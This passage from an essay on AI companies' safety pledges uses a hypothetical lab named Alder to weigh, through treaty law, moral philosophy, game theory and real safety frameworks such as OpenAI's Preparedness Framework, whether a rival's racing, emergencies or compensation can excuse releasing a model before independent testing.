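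Article 60 of the Vienna Convention has a similar rule for treaties. If one of two parties commits a material breach, by repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end it. When a treaty has many parties, one state's breach does not automatically free the rest. They can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it towards the state at fault. Any other party may suspend its own obligations only if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since each state gives up its weapons only because the others do. If Alder, Birch and their competitors had agreed with one another not to release untested models, Alder could argue that Birch's breach had this effect on all of them.

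Even that argument might fail, because Article 60 excludes provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties. A state may not mistreat prisoners of war because its enemy does, since the prisoners would then suffer for a breach they did not commit. A safety pledge also protects people who had no part in what the rival did.

A promisor also cannot justify breaking a commitment by searching for the other side's lapses afterwards. In 1995 Greece agreed not to block its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, from joining international organisations under a provisional name. Greece opposed the country's entry into NATO in 2008, then argued in court that its neighbour had broken the agreement first. In 2011 the International Court of Justice found only one breach by the neighbour, an army unit's use of a banned symbol, which had ended in 2004. Greece had not shown that it opposed the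 NATO bid because of that breach.

Alder has less to rely on than Greece had. Birch promised Alder nothing, so Alder has no breach to cite, and Alder's own pledge was to the public. Suppose that Ethan has promised Felicity to feed her horse on weekdays, and another friend has promised to do it at weekends. If the friend fails to come on Sunday, Ethan must still feed the horse on Monday. The horse needs him even more after a missed day, and Felicity has done nothing to lose her claim. The White House Accord works in much the same way. If one signatory fails to hire an auditor by 31 December, the other five must still hire theirs, because the companies made these commitments in parallel, not in exchange for one another's.

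The excuse "They did not do it" therefore does not release Alder. Birch's conduct could still matter if Alder had written it into the pledge as a condition. It could also matter if it changed what keeping the pledge would achieve, just as Ethan would have no horse to feed if the weekend friend had sold it.

### Hobbes, the Foole and Gauthier

Hobbes took seriously the complaint about going first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he used "covenant" for a contract in which one party performs first and trusts the other to perform later. He thought passion overcomes reason too often for anyone to perform first safely, unless a sovereign will punish those who default. Since his first law of nature requires people to protect themselves, he concluded that agreements resting on trust alone do not bind. He also argues in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, much as Alder's chief executive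 does, that someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

But Hobbes limited this exception. In chapter 14 he says that the fear that cancels a covenant must come from something that happened after the parties made it, such as a new sign that the other side will not perform. If a danger did not stop someone from promising, it cannot excuse them from performing. Birch's habits were well known when Alder made its pledge, so under Hobbes's rule they do not excuse Alder from keeping it.

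The exception also protects only the party who has to perform first. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who says there is no justice and it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so is to one's advantage. His main reply concerns someone whose partner has already performed. Such a person may get away with breaking the covenant, but Hobbes judges the decision by what they could expect, not by how it turned out. He argues that anyone known to break promises will find no allies, and people need allies to survive. Even someone who wins a throne by treachery teaches others to take it the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars find this reply unsatisfying because the expected gain must sometimes exceed the risk. Still, if Birch had held back its own model in April because Alder was doing so, and Alder had then released its model in June, Alder would be in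 the Foole's position.

Gauthier bases his answer on the agreements open to people who are disposed to keep their word, rather than on punishment. The "constrained maximizer" he describes in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate in return, and looks after its own interests with everyone else. This requires people to read one another's dispositions fairly well. Gauthier would therefore not expect Alder to restrain itself beside a company that is certain to race, but he would ask whether Alder is the kind of company that would have held back if Birch had.

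Both philosophers were explaining why the parties to a bargain should keep their word to each other. Alder's users are not parties to any bargain with Birch, so even a good argument that Alder owes Birch no restraint does not affect the users' claim.

### Two games between two laboratories

A simple model shows how much can depend on what each company expects of the other. Alder and Birch each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to Alder and the second is its value to Birch.

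| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that Birch restrains itself. If Alder restrains itself, it expects 4*p*. If it races, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than two thirds. At 80%, Alder expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. At 50%, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. Game theorists call this an **assurance game**, because each company would rather restrain itself if it could be sure the other would too.

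Now suppose that a company racing alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would hold back, Alder would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back too. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**, in which both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

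Whether Alder can fairly blame Birch depends on which game they are in. In the assurance game, Alder may be telling the truth when it says, "We would have waited if Birch had." But if Alder doubts Birch, it should seek assurance, perhaps by offering mutual inspections, and its excuse is weaker if it never tried. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that thinks only of its own payoff would have raced whatever Birch did, so blaming Birch is a pretext.

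Which game the companies are playing depends largely on how much a lead is worth. A six-week lead may be worth little in an ordinary software market, but a great deal if the first company to automate AI research gains a lasting advantage. Governments can also change the payoffs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among developers with government measures that shift incentives and make monitoring easier. A penalty that took 2 points from a lone racer would turn the prisoner's dilemma above into the assurance game, and monitoring could then raise each company's confidence in the other above two thirds.

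A unilateral pledge can make a rival more likely to show restraint. Suppose that in the assurance game Birch sees a 50% chance that Alder will show restraint, and so plans to race. Alder then publishes a firm pledge and hires a tester, and Birch raises its estimate to 90%. Birch now expects a payoff of 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing, so it holds back. Alder therefore can't treat Birch's behaviour as fixed, because it depends partly on what Birch expects Alder to do.

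In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional pledge encourages Birch to race and take 5. A pledge to restrain only while Birch does so works better. If Alder can see what Birch is doing and respond before Birch gains much of a lead, Birch gets roughly 4 by restraining and roughly 2 by racing. But Birch must also trust Alder to apply the condition honestly, because a loose escape clause can cause the racing it was meant to guard against. Suppose that in the assurance game Birch sees a 40% chance that Alder will find a pretext for claiming that Birch is racing. Birch is then only 60% confident that Alder will restrain, so it races and gives Alder a real reason to invoke the clause.

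The payoffs measure what is good for the two companies, but Alder made its pledge to protect people whom either company's models might harm. Alder would be excused only if restraining itself alone were also bad for those people.

### The collective-action argument

When Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, it argued that rivals' conduct can justify doing so. Anthropic reasoned that the people at risk care about the total danger from AI, which depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the others still build the dangerous models. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It may also lose influence over regulation and the standards that other companies copy. Its restraint could therefore leave the world less safe.

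Suppose Birch has published a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and anyone can download it and run it without safeguards. Alder could spend another year perfecting the filters on an equally capable model, but an attacker would use Birch's instead. Meanwhile, Alder would lose the income that pays its biologists to work on defences.

If these facts are right, keeping the pledge would require Alder to leave the people it was meant to protect worse protected, so the argument does not rest on fairness to Alder. This is close to returning the sword to the madman, and Scanlon allowed an exception where keeping a promise would harm the person it was made to. A conditional pledge lets a company promise as much as it can without creating this problem. Companies that would refuse to bind themselves alone may also be willing to sign one.

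The argument depends on three uncertain claims: that the company is more careful than its rivals, that it would lose its influence by stopping, and that nobody would follow its example. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also said in late 2026 that developers who hold back alone can fall behind. It wanted all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at a series of shared thresholds. Yet OpenAI had itself paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position, and it remained a leading developer. That is some evidence that a company can stop briefly without losing its influence, though not that it could stop for two years.

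### Objections to the argument

People wanted safety pledges largely because companies might race each other. If everyone could count on companies to test their models whatever their rivals did, a promise to do so would add little. Under Hobbes's rule, only something new could excuse a company that made its pledge in a competitive industry. Birch's publication of a dangerous model might qualify, but its ordinary haste would not.

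Every company can also make the same argument. Birch can cite Alder's June release to justify its own next one, and a third company can cite both. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, GovAI, 2025) warns that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others. If each believes it is the careful one, each will conclude that the world needs it in the lead. The least responsible company then sets the standard for all. Standards may also slip gradually, in steps that each seem too small to matter. If ten companies each independently add a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%.

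Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at their mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an injury they caused together. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

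The promisor also decides for itself whether a rival's conduct frees it, and this is difficult to judge. It has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would know less about a competitor's model, and outsiders cannot see some safeguards.

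Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the type of danger. A terrorist with access to Birch's model may gain nothing from Alder's, but only if the terrorist knows what Birch's model can do, can easily switch to it, and could not achieve more by using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model, whatever other companies sell. Each poorly protected model also adds to the risk that a model escapes human control.

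The collective-action argument is therefore most convincing when a specific dangerous ability is already freely available. It may then justify relaxing the safeguard against that ability, but not dropping a whole safety policy. It gives little support to Alder's June release, because Alder's users are exposed to any faults in its model, and Birch's conduct doesn't make those faults less likely.

### How companies have written the condition

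OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its safety framework, contains one of the more careful versions. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Models with "High" capability in one of these areas need adequate safeguards before release. Models with "Critical" capability need them during development too, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what they are. Under section 4.3, on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

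- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI can use this clause only if a rival has already raced. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered a rival that was merely on track to do so. The third condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may fall to the other's level. But a third company with almost no safeguards could still lead both to reduce theirs to just above its own level. The section also doesn't provide for restoring the safeguards once the rival improves.

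OpenAI makes all these findings itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, recommends what to do, and senior leadership decides. Section 4.2 also lets the group consider the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore lower the standard without triggering section 4.3 or its public notice requirement.

Other companies gave themselves more room. The table is based on the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

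| Company and date | How other developers' conduct counts | Could outsiders see the company using it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards after a rival produces a dangerous system without comparable ones | Yes, if it gives the public notice it promised |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones | Not unless it chose to explain |
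| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if similar public models have weaker security | Not unless it chose to explain |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | Hardly, because the threshold itself contains the comparison |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download | Hardly, for the same reason |

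Meta's version gives the public the least protection. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that the catastrophe would have happened without its model. Neither model then counts as critical, so neither company has departed from its pledge or has anything to announce.

Rivals' conduct can add to a company's duties as well as reduce them. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, though not necessarily to delaying a model for it. If Anthropic relies heavily on other developers' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. That is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but both bodies are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

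OpenAI's clause may not last in its 2025 form. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it, after its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company that revises such a clause so near a threshold faces the same suspicion over its timing that Anthropic did.

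### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some cited what competitors were doing. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

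The four companies still received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks: B− for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind and C− for Meta. Four others had published no framework and scored D− or F. Companies that retreated from their pledges therefore still scored higher than those that had never made one, so the grades gave companies no reason to think they would have done better without a pledge.

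The finding about pauses has a narrower basis than the headline suggests. The detailed discussion attributes the criticism of Anthropic to one reviewer, and the claims about the other three companies to one reviewer as well. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how many of the seven reviewers agreed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it depends mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims. It set no fixed weights for the indicators, so two reviewers could give different grades based on the same evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

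However, the companies' own documents support much of the finding. Before Anthropic's version 3.0, Williams and colleagues found that the first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not take competitors' models into account, but later versions did. Meta's first framework already took them into account, so any retreat by Meta must concern something else. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the Index, he said that companies now plan to release systems even when this is "demonstrably unsafe". OpenAI's section 4.3 does not go that far, since it rules out changes that meaningfully increase the overall risk.

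The Index also describes a stalemate. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But each wanted several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none would commit to going first. In an assurance game, companies that all wait for one another can end up racing even though each would prefer to stop. Since the Index's evidence cutoff in June, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back for a time without such an agreement, so they did not need their rivals to move first, at least for short pauses.

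## When do weightier reasons justify breaking a promise?

Neither a price war nor Birch's conduct frees Alder from its pledge, so the pledge still binds on 1 June. But Alder may have a reason to release its new model that matters more than the pledge. Suppose hospitals use its older model to check prescriptions, the older model sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, and the new one corrects the fault. An outside report on the new model would be just as useful as before, so the pledge still serves its purpose, but every week of waiting puts patients at risk.

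### Ross on competing duties

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that a promise gives way when another duty is more pressing. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should miss the meeting to help the victims of a serious accident. In his view, this is because relieving distress is the more pressing duty in that situation, not because it produces more good. Ross rejected Immanuel Kant's view that the duty to keep a promise never gives way to a duty such as relieving distress. He also rejected G. E. Moore's view that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, which means a promise gives way whenever breaking it would do more good. Ross thought neither view fitted what people believe on reflection.

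Ross called these competing duties "prima facie", though he apologised for the phrase because it suggests that they may be illusory. Philosophers now usually call them pro tanto obligations. His list includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, doing good and not injuring others, and he considered the duty not to injure stricter than the duty to do good.

Ross tested Moore's view with a case in which keeping a promise would bring the promisee 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. Moore's view requires breaking the promise. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify that, even if the extra unit went to the promisee.

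Moore's defenders can reply that breaking a promise also weakens people's confidence in promises. If keeping the promise adds *x* units of confidence and breaking it destroys *y*, we compare 1,000 + *x* with 1,001 − *y*, and keeping the promise will usually win. Ross answered that one can raise the gain from breaking it. Once that gain exceeds *x* + *y*, even slightly, Moore's view again requires breaking the promise. Ross also suspected that people exaggerate how much one broken promise affects general confidence. If two men are dying alone together, a promise between them still binds, although nobody else will know whether they kept it.

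Ross offered no formula for how much larger the gain must be. He thought a person could only study the situation and form a considered opinion, which might be wrong. When critics asked for a principle, he replied that Moore's followers also had no principle for comparing goods such as knowledge and pleasure. That is a fair reply to Moore, but it doesn't help an outsider check whether Alder's managers have weighed their reasons honestly.

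### Raz on reasons that do not count

On Raz's view, the promisor has less discretion because a promise excludes some reasons for breaking it. A promise to go on holiday with a friend, for example, excludes the appeal of a better holiday. Other reasons can still justify breaking the promise. In an example from Heuer (2023), *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, an elderly relative's urgent need can justify missing a promised lunch with a friend, even if the promisor has no duty to help the relative.

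The excluded reasons are still real. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school solely in the child's interests, and the best school turns out to be expensive and far away. The fees and the long journey are still burdens, and the parent would have been lucky if the cheap school nearby had also been the best. Similarly, Alder's managers may be right that waiting for the tester costs a great deal, and still be wrong to release early for that reason.

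Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. A critic of such reasons might say that the promise to the friend just outweighs the better holiday. The two views lead to different conclusions when the stakes rise. If promises only outweigh other reasons, a large enough profit would justify a June release. If Alder's pledge excludes profit, no amount of profit would be enough by itself, though the jobs that depend on it might still count.

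It can be hard to decide which reasons a particular promise rules out as grounds for breaking it. People know roughly what these are for a promise to have lunch, but they have no settled understanding of them for a public pledge. A reasonable approach is to ask which temptations the pledge was meant to guard against. For a pledge to wait for outside tests, these plainly include the temptations to protect sales and to keep to the release schedule.

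### Rawls and the plea of general benefit

Companies that depart from a pledge usually appeal to everyone's benefit rather than to their own revenue. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argued that promisors may not use this defence, even if the practice of promising exists only because it benefits everyone. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. Someone may argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time is either joking or doesn't understand the game.

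Rawls thought promising worked in the same way. When people promise, they give up the right to decide later by what would be best on the whole, so that others can make plans. A promisor may ask whether a recognised exception applies, but "weighing the case on its merits is not open to him." Rawls allowed that there might be an exception when keeping the promise would have extremely severe consequences, but he did not accept the defence that breaking it was simply best on the whole.

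Rawls applied this to a secret promise that a son makes to his dying father about the family estate. The son might ask whether the practice of promising should accept general benefit as a reason for breaking such promises. Rawls thought the son would find good reasons why it should not, because if it did, people could no longer ask for a kind of promise that they often want.

Act-consequentialists, who judge each action by its own results, reject this reasoning. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) attacks the general idea that good results justify rules and rules then justify actions, though he does not mention Rawls. Suppose following a rule has the best results in 99% of cases, but someone knows the present case is an exception. Smart calls following the rule anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He compares such a person to a navigator who has correctly calculated the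 ship's position but steers by an almanac that is wrong 1% of the time.

Smart's main example is a promise to a friend dying on a desert island. The promisor agrees to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but after being rescued gives it to a hospital, which can do more good with it. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it does not weaken anyone's trust. Smart thinks the hospital is the right choice. He admits that he would probably keep the promise himself, out of habit, and that other people would be right to condemn him if he broke it. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism for and against*, he adds that those who put a rule before preventing avoidable suffering face a charge of heartlessness.

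Rawls has a partial reply to Smart. The rules of promising define what a promise is, so they can't fail in 1% of cases the way an almanac's predictions of the stars' positions can. But a chess player who sees that a neighbour's house is on fire should leave the game, and the rules of chess give no reason to stay. Similarly, Rawls's argument shows that the practice of promising doesn't accept general benefit as an excuse, but it doesn't show why people should stay within the practice when leaving it would do more good. That requires a further reason, such as fairness to others who have kept their promises or the claim of the person who received this one.

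The two views are closer in practice than they seem. Rawls allows an exception for extremely severe consequences, and Smart expects that people who count every effect will rarely decide to break a useful rule. They disagree mainly about moderate gains, the kind a company with a late tester can usually cite.

### Infringing a right and violating it

Even if Alder has a good enough reason, it still has to consider the people it owed the report to. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), distinguished between infringing a right and violating it. Someone **infringes** a right by doing something the holder has a right that they not do, and **violates** it if doing so is also wrong. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the porch of someone who is out of town. Anyone who breaks open the box to save the child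 infringes the owner's rights without violating them, but should still pay for the box and the drug.

Thomson argues that the rescuer owes the owner compensation because the owner's claim survived, although something more important outweighed it. Some philosophers reply that property rights never covered such emergencies. On their view, the rescuer infringed nothing but should pay because it would be unfair for the owner alone to bear the cost of saving the child. Both sides agree that a person can owe compensation for a justified act.

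Minnesota's highest court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). During a violent storm in Duluth, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The ship repeatedly struck the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court held that the crew had acted prudently, but that the shipowner still had to pay for the damage because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

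Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress should feel compunction, though not shame, and has a duty to "make up somehow" to the promisee for breaking it. Thomson added in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that a person who expects to infringe a claim should first ask for release, if there is time.

What a promisor owes after breaking a promise depends partly on whether the reason for the promise still exists. Riedener and Schwind describe Nathan, who promised his children that he would not smoke and then had a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology and must not smoke again, because they still have an interest in his health. Melody promised to be faithful to Lynn but had a long affair that ended their relationship. She owes Lynn an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she does not have to stay celibate.

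Nathan and Melody had no good excuse, but the same test applies when breaking a promise is justified. If Alder releases the new model in June to protect patients, users will still want the tester's findings in July, so Alder still owes them the report. It should also tell them on the day of release what nobody outside the company has checked, and help anyone who has to pay for their own tests because the report is late.

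### Necessity in international law

States often say that an emergency left them no choice. In its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission set out when this defence, called **necessity**, can succeed. Under Article 25, a state may depart from an obligation on this ground only if:

- the departure is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
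- it does not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community;
- the obligation itself does not rule out the defence;
- the state did not contribute to the emergency.

The Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the oil still on board.

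Hungary had less success with the defence in the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case. It argued that the Danube dams endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that these were essential interests, but found the dangers too uncertain and said Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, such as treating the river water. Hungary had also helped bring the situation about. The Court did accept that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to happen.

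Even with a test this strict, tribunals can disagree about whether a state has met it. Argentina had promised foreign investors that gas companies could calculate their charges in dollars, but it stopped the practice when its economy collapsed in 2001. Two American investors brought claims under the same treaty. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected the defence of necessity, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis, and awarded the investor $133 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), a different tribunal accepted the defence for about seventeen months of the same crisis.

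Under Article 27, the state must also return to its obligation once the emergency is over, and it may still owe compensation for material loss even if its defence succeeds. Hungary conceded that it would have had to compensate Czechoslovakia even if its defence had succeeded. The *LG&E* tribunal, however, decided that Argentina owed nothing for losses during those seventeen months.

The fault in Alder's older model meets some of these conditions. Patients are receiving dangerous advice now, so the peril is grave and imminent. But releasing the new model is probably not the only way to protect them. Alder could warn the hospitals, or stop the older model from answering questions about doses until the report is ready. If the hospitals cannot manage without a working model, Alder must also consider whether an untested replacement might put the same patients in greater danger.

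The last condition is harder to apply because Alder built the faulty model, and a strict reading of Article 25 would therefore deny it the defence. That may make sense for states, which might otherwise create emergencies to escape their treaties. But a moral rule that left patients without help because Alder was to blame for the danger would be strange. A driver who has caused an accident has more reason than a passer-by to miss lunch and help the victims. Alder's fault should increase what it owes afterwards, but it should not stop Alder from protecting the patients.

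### The Alder case in numbers

Now suppose that the older model is safe and Alder has only ordinary reasons to release early. Releasing on 1 June instead of 15 July brings Alder and its users 40 units of benefit. Breaking the pledge does 10 units of harm, mostly through lost trust. The new model may have a serious fault that the outside tests would catch, and releasing it with that fault would do 1,000 units of harm.

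If *p* is the probability of the fault, the expected value of releasing early is 40 − 10 − 1,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 3%.

| Probability of the fault | Expected harm | Net value of releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | +20 |
| 2% | 20 | +10 |
| 3% | 30 | 0 |
| 6% | 60 | −30 |

Alder's engineers estimate the probability at 2%, so releasing early seems better by 10 units. But their past estimates have been three times too low. They gave each of their last fifty updates a 2% chance of a serious fault, which implies about one fault in total, but the outside tester found three. Tripling the new estimate gives 6%, which makes releasing early worse by 30 units.

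The engineers might object that three faults in fifty updates could be bad luck. Even if the risk had been 2% every time, there would have been about an 8% chance of three or more faults. But Alder doesn't have to be sure that its engineers are too optimistic. If it thinks 2% and 6% are equally likely to be right, its overall estimate is 4%, and it should wait. Releasing early is better only if Alder thinks there is less than a one-in-four chance that 6% is right.

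The other figures are uncertain too. If the fault would do 2,000 units of harm, the probability must be below 1.5%. The estimate of the damage from breaking the pledge is perhaps the least reliable, since nobody can measure trust in the same units as sales.

This calculation is also the most favourable to Alder, because it weighs the promise like any other consideration. Smart could accept it. Ross would not think a surplus of 10 units enough, even at a probability of 2%. If he required a surplus of at least 20, the probability could be no higher than 1%. He would also give the harm extra weight, because he thought injuring people was worse than failing to benefit them.

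On Raz's view, some of the 40 units should not count. Suppose that 25 of them are Alder's own revenue and 15 are benefits to users. Without the revenue, the expected value is 15 − 10 − 1,000*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 0.5%. Rawls would let Alder make this calculation only if waiting would have extremely severe consequences, and losing 40 units is hardly that when a fault would lose 1,000.

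### Who should estimate the risk?

Even Smart distrusted people who make such calculations about their own affairs. His example was an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. Smart concluded that someone like this may get better results by following the ordinary rule than by working out the consequences. Alder's managers have the same problem, since their targets and bonuses may depend on a June release.

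Alder's engineers know the model best, and it would be foolish to ignore them, but theirs should not be the only opinion. The outside tester already has some results and could give an interim estimate. The tester may lean the other way and overstate the risk, because people will blame it for missing a fault but rarely for causing an unnecessary delay. An insurer has a more direct reason to be accurate. If it charged a premium of 60 units to cover the 1,000 units of harm, that would imply it put the risk at no more than about 6%, and somewhat lower after allowing for its costs and profit. But insurers estimate risk from past claims, and there are none for a new kind of model.

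It would be sensible to ask several people for estimates before any of them sees the others' figures. If the estimates fall on both sides of 3%, Alder should wait, since it is asking for an exception to its own promise. Alder could also publish the estimates, and later what happened, so that outsiders could use its record to adjust its estimates, as the tester's three faults were used here. METR could recalculate Anthropic's figure for the acceleration of research only because Anthropic had shown it the confidential report.

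The calculation also depends on how bad a fault would be for a patient and how much a broken pledge matters to the people who trusted it. Engineers may know how likely a fault is, but they have no special authority to decide these things. Alder should ask the people affected, or someone who represents them, before it puts numbers on them.

### Can a promisor pay to escape?

Some economists and lawyers argue that compensating the other party can itself justify breaking a contract, an idea called **efficient breach**. Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to sell a machine for $100,000 to a buyer who values it at $120,000. A second buyer then offers $150,000. The manufacturer sells to the second buyer and pays the first buyer $20,000, which is what the first buyer would have gained from the deal. The manufacturer keeps $130,000 instead of $100,000, and the first buyer is no worse off. American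 courts generally permit this, because they usually award the disappointed party money instead of ordering the other side to perform.

Shiffrin objected in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007) that a promisor has to do what they promised and cannot decide alone to pay instead. If the law treats payment as good enough, she argued, it makes it harder for people to maintain the habit of keeping their word, on which contracts depend. The extra $30,000 was also arguably the first buyer's to make, since they had a claim to the machine and could have resold it to the second buyer.

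Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz replied in *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011) that critics misunderstand what businesses promise each other. They argued that when experienced companies contract for goods, the seller promises either to deliver them or to pay the buyer what delivery would have been worth, so a seller who pays has kept the promise. Buyers accept this arrangement, they argued, because sellers charge less if they have that choice.

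Most people do not understand promises in this way, though it is plausible that two companies with good lawyers do. For *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (2009), Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron used online questionnaires to ask people to read about broken contracts and judge what the party at fault had done and should pay. Participants were harsher on someone who broke a contract to make a larger profit than on someone who did it to avoid a loss. The theory of efficient breach treats the two alike, because the other party loses the same amount.

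In a 2010 follow-up study, Wilkinson-Ryan found that people were more willing to break a contract if it stated in advance what they would have to pay. This gives Markovits and Schwartz some support, because it suggests that people can treat payment as a legitimate alternative when the parties have agreed on it. The questionnaires are mainly evidence of what people take a contract to promise, which a promisor should know, but they don't prove that either kind of breach is wrong.

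Alder's pledge did not offer payment as an alternative to the report, and nobody accepted a lower price in return for that option. Alder would also struggle to compensate everyone a fault might harm, and no payment can make up for a death. Alder could have pledged either to publish a report before each release or to give $50 million to a fund for independent testing. It could then release the model in June without a report, pay the money and keep its word. But people would have known from the start that Alder might release an untested model, and hospitals might well have chosen a different supplier.

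## When is postponement a way of keeping faith?

Alder cannot buy its way out of its pledge, but it might ask for more time. Lateness is often a minor fault. If a borrower repays £500 on Tuesday instead of Monday, the lender gets nearly everything promised, and a day's interest would cover the rest. But if a baker delivers a birthday cake the day after the party, the baker has failed, however good the cake is.

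The difference is what the date was for. The lender wanted money, and the date only set how long they would be without it. The baker's customer wanted a cake for a party. But if the lender needed the £500 on Monday to avoid eviction, and the borrower knew it, repaying it on Tuesday is too late, like delivering the cake after the party.

Other promises fix the order of events instead of a date. A swimming teacher who promises to check the depth of a lake before the children dive can check at noon or at four, provided the children wait. Checking after they dive would break the promise rather than keep it late. Similarly, Alder can wait as long as necessary for the report and still keep its pledge, provided it holds back the model until the report arrives.

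If Alder releases the model first, people use it without the safeguard until the report arrives. Even a short delay can matter, because the harm may be concentrated in the first weeks and may be impossible to undo. Suppose Alder expects to sell the model for two years and publishes the report on 15 July, 44 days after release. Its sales director might point out that the report would still be available for 94% of those two years. But a patient who gets the wrong dose in June gains nothing from a warning in July, and many hospitals will decide in the first few weeks whether to install the model. If Alder also let people download it, nobody could recall the copies made before the report came out, even if the report were only one day late.

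It therefore matters whether a company is postponing its product or its safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The delay made customers wait but didn't reduce anyone's protection.

### What the law does about lateness

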